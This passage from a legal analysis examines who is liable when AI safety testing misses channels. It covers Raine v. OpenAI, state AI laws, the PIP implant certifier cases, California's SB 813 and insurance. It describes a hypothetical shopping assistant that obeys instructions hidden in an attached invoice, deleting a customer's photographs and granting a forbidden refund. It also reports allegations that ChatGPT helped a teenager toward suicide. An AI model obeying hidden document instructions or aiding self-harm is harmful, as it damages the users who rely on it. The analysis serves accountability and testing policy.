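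If every published attack created a duty to test, small companies could not keep up, because researchers publish new attacks constantly. Many of these attacks work only in a laboratory or against one old model. The Hand formula partly deals with this, because a company isn't negligent for failing to guard against a well-known attack that is unlikely to be used or very expensive to prevent. Publication should carry the most weight when the attack is cheap to carry out, works on similar products, and uses a channel that the company deliberately opened. The company's own logs can matter even more than publication, since a retailer that has already seen one strange invoice has less excuse than one that could have read about such invoices in a conference paper.

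### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known American case about a gap in AI safety tests doesn't involve an attacker. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help. Their claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

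Part of the parents' complaint concerns how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model their son used. They rely on test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with a later model, GPT-5. They infer from these results that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single harmful questions, without continuing the conversation. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions under that method, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation.

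The complaint also quotes a post that OpenAI published on the day the parents first sued. "Our safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges," the company wrote, and it said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. The parents treat this as an admission that OpenAI knew its safeguards failed in long conversations and hid it. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in the post, but that doesn't establish when the company discovered it.

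The model scored perfectly on single messages but lower in longer conversations. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the requests in the longer tests may also have been harder. Still, the scores are consistent with later studies of long conversations, and the perfect score was clearly a misleading guide to how the model would perform in them.

The parents also allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. They say that until May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and then replaced those instructions with ones to keep the conversation going. Ostrovsky (2025) reported this change when the parents amended their complaint. A jury could decide the case on these grounds without deciding whether the tests were adequate.

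OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. Its answer to his family's complaint lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The company argues that Raine broke its rules, including one against bypassing its safeguards. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

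If that count is right, the safeguards often worked, but the count doesn't show how ChatGPT responded in the conversations that mattered most. A failure rate on a test also can't show what caused one person's death. The misuse defence will probably depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen that a distressed teenager would keep talking and rephrase a request after a refusal.

In February 2026, the court in San Francisco grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The coordination order, *Order Re* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. According to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a central question in the litigation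 is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. The parents' claims about the tests remain allegations.

The case matters for untested channels because an ordinary user can reach one without looking for it. According to the complaint, Adam Raine was having more than 300 chats a day by April 2025. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate someone having 300 chats a day would meet a failure almost daily. A developer can also foresee long conversations more easily than a trick with an old invoice file, since a company that designs a chatbot for long conversations can expect people to have them.

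### Laws that reward companies for finding their own faults

Test results can be cited in a complaint, so some legislators have tried to reduce the legal risk of testing. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, a court can't hold a company liable for a violation the company discovered through testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming. Companies also get 60 days to fix a violation after the state's attorney general notifies them.

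This defence would do little for the retailer. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so the defence doesn't apply when a customer sues for negligence. Most of the law's prohibitions on private companies also cover only intentional acts, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or crime, which a company would be unlikely to need a red team to discover.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and its defence was stricter. A company had to find the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fix it, and follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as NIST's. In 2025, legislators postponed the Act's start to the end of June 2026 to allow time for changes. The 2024 wording shows how such a defence can work, but a company would need to check the current law before relying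 on it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a similar idea since the 1990s. A company that discovers a violation through its own audit can avoid much of the penalty, but normally only if it reports the violation within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The duty to report makes this policy better for the public than the Texas defence, because other people learn about the problem.

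### Whether liability makes companies test more

A company that must pay for all the harm its product causes has a reason to look for weak channels. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the retailer's document channel has a weakness that would do €500,000 of damage. Testing costs €5,000 and always finds the weakness if it exists, and a repair costs €20,000. Testing the channel and repairing any weakness found would cost €7,000 on average, while doing nothing would cost €50,000 on average.

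But the retailer may save money by not testing if few victims win compensation. If it pays for only a tenth of the harm, doing nothing costs it €5,000, less than testing would. In this example, testing is worthwhile only if the retailer expects to pay for more than 14% of the harm. Many victims of a hidden instruction will never learn what happened, so the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions may affect testing as much as its definition of a defect does.

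Companies also worry that testing will create evidence against them. *Raine* gives them some reason to, since the parents took the 73.5% score from results that OpenAI had published after testing its models more realistically. If OpenAI had tested only with single messages, the complaint could not have cited that score. A company is most exposed when it finds a weakness, records it and doesn't fix it, because an American jury can then award punitive damages on top of compensation.

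Failing to test is a poor defence in Europe, where the standard is what anyone could have discovered, and a company without test results will struggle to rebut a presumption against it. In an American negligence case, not knowing about the flaw may help a company more, but only if a reasonable company would also have left the channel untested. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so a company can fix its product without admitting fault.

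Legislators could reduce the remaining fear by keeping test records out of court if the company promptly repaired the weakness and reported it to a regulator. The customer who lost her photographs would still need evidence for her claim, so the protection should cover only the company's own report, not the logs of what the assistant did.

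## Liability of the tester, and legal protection for certified products

The customer who lost her photographs might also sue the firm that tested the assistant, especially if the retailer has gone bankrupt. Thousands of women were in a similar position after the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with an unapproved gel. Because PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body whose certificates had allowed PIP to sell the implants.

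### What PIP hid and what TÜV Rheinland checked

The attacker in this case was the tested firm, PIP. Its approved design specified silicone gel from an American supplier, Nusil, but from late 2002 PIP filled many implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance. Before each one, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid all signs of the industrial silicone, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court.

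PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality-management system and examine the implants' design documents. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) stresses that the certifier never tested the implants, because EU law required only a certified management system for this type of device.

PIP disguised its records less carefully than its factory. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database but left the figures for Nusil gel unchanged. Those figures showed that it bought none in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors inspected the purchasing department in November of that year.

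### The EU ruling in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at the invoices and delivery notes. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The Court also found that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left to national law the question of when a careless notified body has to compensate them.

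### How German and French courts diverged

The Bundesgerichtshof (2017) dismissed Schmitt's appeal four months later. In 2020 it was more open to a health insurer's claim for about €50,000 for further operations on 26 women. It held that patients couldn't rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had signed it to get access to the market. But it also held that the law on notified bodies exists partly to protect patients, so a careless notified body could in principle owe them damages without a contract. The court sent the case back to a lower court.

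This did not lead to many successful claims. TÜV Rheinland reports that the last German claim failed in 2023, after more than 240 decisions in its favour, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. It calls the German courts unanimous "across all instances", which overlooks the 2020 ruling.

In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence also cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but a higher court overturned that decision. In 2021 the Aix court found the company liable and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 for anxiety to each of 13,456 women, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court rejected claims from another 6,205 women whose documents didn't establish that they had the certified model.

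The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in 2023. The missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed the fraud. But the Aix court had blamed TÜV Rheinland for implants going back to April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the auditors should have noticed it. The Cour de cassation therefore sent the rest of that case to a court in Lyon. French rulings in 2024 again accepted that the certifier could be liable, as Bandon-Tourret and Clarac report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

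Courts in both countries were applying the same EU ruling, so the outcome depended largely on what counted as a warning sign. TÜV Rheinland argued that matching gel purchases to implants was a complex calculation, because PIP bought many materials for many products, and that an auditor would do it only if something already looked wrong. That is a reasonable objection to checking every material at every audit, but a much weaker one for 2004, when PIP bought none of the only approved gel. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced inspections of makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

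### The American rule on safety checks for others

An injured person in the United States usually has no contract with the tester either. American courts often turn to section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars. It applies to anyone who provides a service to one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect someone else. If the provider is careless, it can be liable for physical harm to that other person in any of these situations:

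- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
- The client or the injured person relied on the service, and the harm resulted from that.

In January 1963, a fire extinguisher exploded in a Virginia apartment building and injured Allen Hempstead, who was helping to put out a fire. The extinguisher's label included the words "Tested 500 pounds" and "Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc., Inspected". Underwriters' Laboratories, a non-profit testing organisation, had neither made nor sold the extinguisher, and it asked the court to reject Hempstead's claim without a trial.

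Steel, the federal judge in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), refused. He found no earlier decision about a testing company, but thought Virginia's courts would apply section 324A. The laboratory would therefore have to pay if Hempstead proved that it had carelessly approved a dangerous design and that this caused his injury. The ruling established that the laboratory owed a duty of care, but did not decide whether it had breached that duty.

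Steel reasoned that a careless approval left users at greater risk than a careful one would have. By that standard, almost any careless test increases the risk. A stricter judge might compare the careless test with no test at all, and conclude that a tester who misses an existing flaw hasn't made anything worse. Hempstead could still have argued reliance, because the county's fire code let officials rely on the laboratory's listings when they chose extinguishers for apartment buildings.

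### An AI auditor whose report names its channels

Suppose the testing firm reports that it ran 1,000 short English chats and did not test documents, images, other languages or long conversations. The customer would probably lose her case against the firm, because Section 324A requires care in the service the firm undertook, and the firm never undertook to test documents. A court might also decide that deleted photographs aren't physical harm and that a forbidden refund is a purely financial loss.

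She would have a better chance if the report listed documents as a tested channel but the firm had tried only ten harmless invoices. It would also help her if the firm had let the retailer display a badge that said "tested for robustness" and stated no limits, because the badge, like the label on the extinguisher, would reach people who never see the report.

Warning signs might also extend an auditor's duties beyond its stated scope. Suppose the firm notices in the logs that the assistant once followed instructions in an attached invoice. Under the French courts' reasoning, the firm should investigate or at least tell the retailer, even though the contract covers only English chats. The comparison is imperfect because those courts were enforcing duties that EU law gave to notified bodies, which a private firm testing a shopping assistant does not have. But an auditor with access to a company's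 internal records will see more warning signs, so this access may increase the auditor's legal risk as well as improve the audit.

### How contracts shift the loss

The auditor can reduce this risk through its contract. It can use a scope statement to limit what it promises to examine, a disclaimer to state that a pass is no guarantee or that only the client may rely on the report, and a liability cap to limit how much the client can recover.

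Suppose the auditor carelessly approves the document channel, an attack then does €500,000 of damage, and the contract caps the auditor's liability at €50,000. If the retailer has to compensate its customers in full, it bears the other €450,000. If the report had excluded documents, the retailer would bear the full €500,000. A cap generally doesn't bind customers, because they never agreed to it, but a clear disclaimer makes it harder for them to argue that they relied on the report. If the retailer is bankrupt, the customers bear whatever the auditor doesn't owe.

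Liability gives auditors a reason to keep the scope of a test narrow. Suppose a firm would earn €5,000, after its costs, by adding documents to the test. If there is a 2% chance that it carelessly misses a weakness and has to pay €500,000, the average cost is €10,000, and it should decline the work. The buyer then gets a report that is accurate and exposes the auditor to little liability, but does not cover the weakest channel.

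With a cap of €100,000, the average cost falls to €2,000 and the firm should accept. A moderate cap can therefore lead to a broader audit, although a very low one would give the firm little reason to work carefully. A certifier could also require the retailer to name the tested channels wherever it advertises the result, so that customers know what was tested.

### California's SB 813

Some legislators have proposed protecting the developer as well, as a reward for submitting to an audit. California's SB 813 began as a strong version of this idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the original text, under which the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of them. The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature:

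| Version | What certification or an audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gives a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amended after an April 2025 hearing | Makes the court presume that the developer took due care, unless there is evidence to the contrary |
| Signed September 2026 | Counts as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

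Legislators deleted the presumption, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, and companies that do may pay them market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

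The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The day he signed it, the governor also signed a companion law, AB 1405. That law creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

Other legislators would make audits compulsory, which would remove the need for a reward. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois legislature had passed it by July, and the governor had signalled that he would sign it. A draft federal bill would license independent verification organisations and require large developers to use one twice a year.

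### Arguments over protection for certified developers

The main argument for legal protection is that it makes developers more likely to agree to voluntary audits, which are expensive and can produce evidence against the developer. Protection also makes the law more predictable, since a small company can follow a published standard more easily than it can guess what a jury will consider reasonable. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 argued that independent experts could keep standards up to date more easily than a traditional government agency could.

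The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that a developer with a certificate would have little reason to keep looking for dangers. A company that used the certified product would even have a reason not to look, because if it found a danger and harm followed, the harm might seem intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards.

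The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. A special defence therefore makes the most difference when the standard was inadequate.

The original defence worked especially badly for untested channels. Certifiers had to explain how they would specify the scope of each certificate, but the defence required only that the product had a certificate when the injury happened. If a certifier had approved the retailer's assistant after 1,000 English chats, the retailer could have used that certificate as a defence against a claim about an invoice. It would then have expected to pay for none of the harm and would have saved money by never testing documents.

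### Protection limited to what the auditor tested

A compromise would protect a developer only under the conditions the auditor tested, and would withdraw that protection if the developer or the auditor ignored known attacks. The customer who lost her photographs could still sue the retailer, because nobody tested documents.

The credit assistant is a harder case. Its engineers tested 1,000 PDFs but missed an older type of invoice file. Even if an independent auditor had run the same tests, the retailer could argue that they covered documents in general, and a victim would reply that they covered only PDFs. The law could settle this by protecting only what the report expressly lists and resolving any doubt against the developer. Developers would then want detailed reports on many channels, which would counteract the auditor's preference for a narrow scope.

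The rule would also have to account for how the auditor tested each channel. Legal protection against claims arising from deliberate attacks should require adaptive red-teaming, with a stated minimum of skill and time.

A known attack is also difficult to define. If the law counts only attacks that the developer knew about, developers will avoid reading reports. If it counts every published attack, the protection may disappear within weeks. A workable rule might count attacks that somebody reported to the developer or that a competent search would have found, and allow a short time for repairs.

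With all these conditions, the law would protect a developer from liability mainly for new attacks that a capable red team had missed, in a channel and product version that the team had tested. A developer would probably win an American negligence case about such an attack anyway. The compromise would make the outcome quicker and more predictable, but that may not be enough to persuade a reluctant developer to accept an audit. Stronger protection would be more persuasive because it would excuse failures the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

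The compromise would change more in the EU, where taking care is no defence under the Product Liability Directive, but the effect would be to move losses from manufacturers to injured customers. California's final wording seems better because it lets a jury in a case about an invoice give considerable weight to an audit of hostile documents and almost none to an audit of English chats.

### Insurance

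Insurers can reward testing without taking away anyone's right to sue. In the earlier example, testing the document channel and repairing any weakness cost €7,000 on average and prevented an average loss of €50,000. An insurer covering this loss can therefore cut the premium by much more than the tests and repairs cost.

Insurers have supported product testing before, as when the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurance industry body, sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories. An insurer has good reason to ask which channels an auditor left untested, because it may have to pay for losses from an attack through one of them. But it can also exclude those channels from the policy, which leaves the retailer with the loss.

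An insurer that tests its clients' systems may take on some of a tester's liability. In *Johnson v. Aetna Casualty and Surety Company* (1972), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts persuasive in deciding what a liability insurer owed a fireman who had died.

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance, unless their state takes on the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The amount of cover matters when one certificate applies to a product that thousands of people use. The provisional payments to the 13,456 women in France came to about €40 million, before any compensation for physical injuries.
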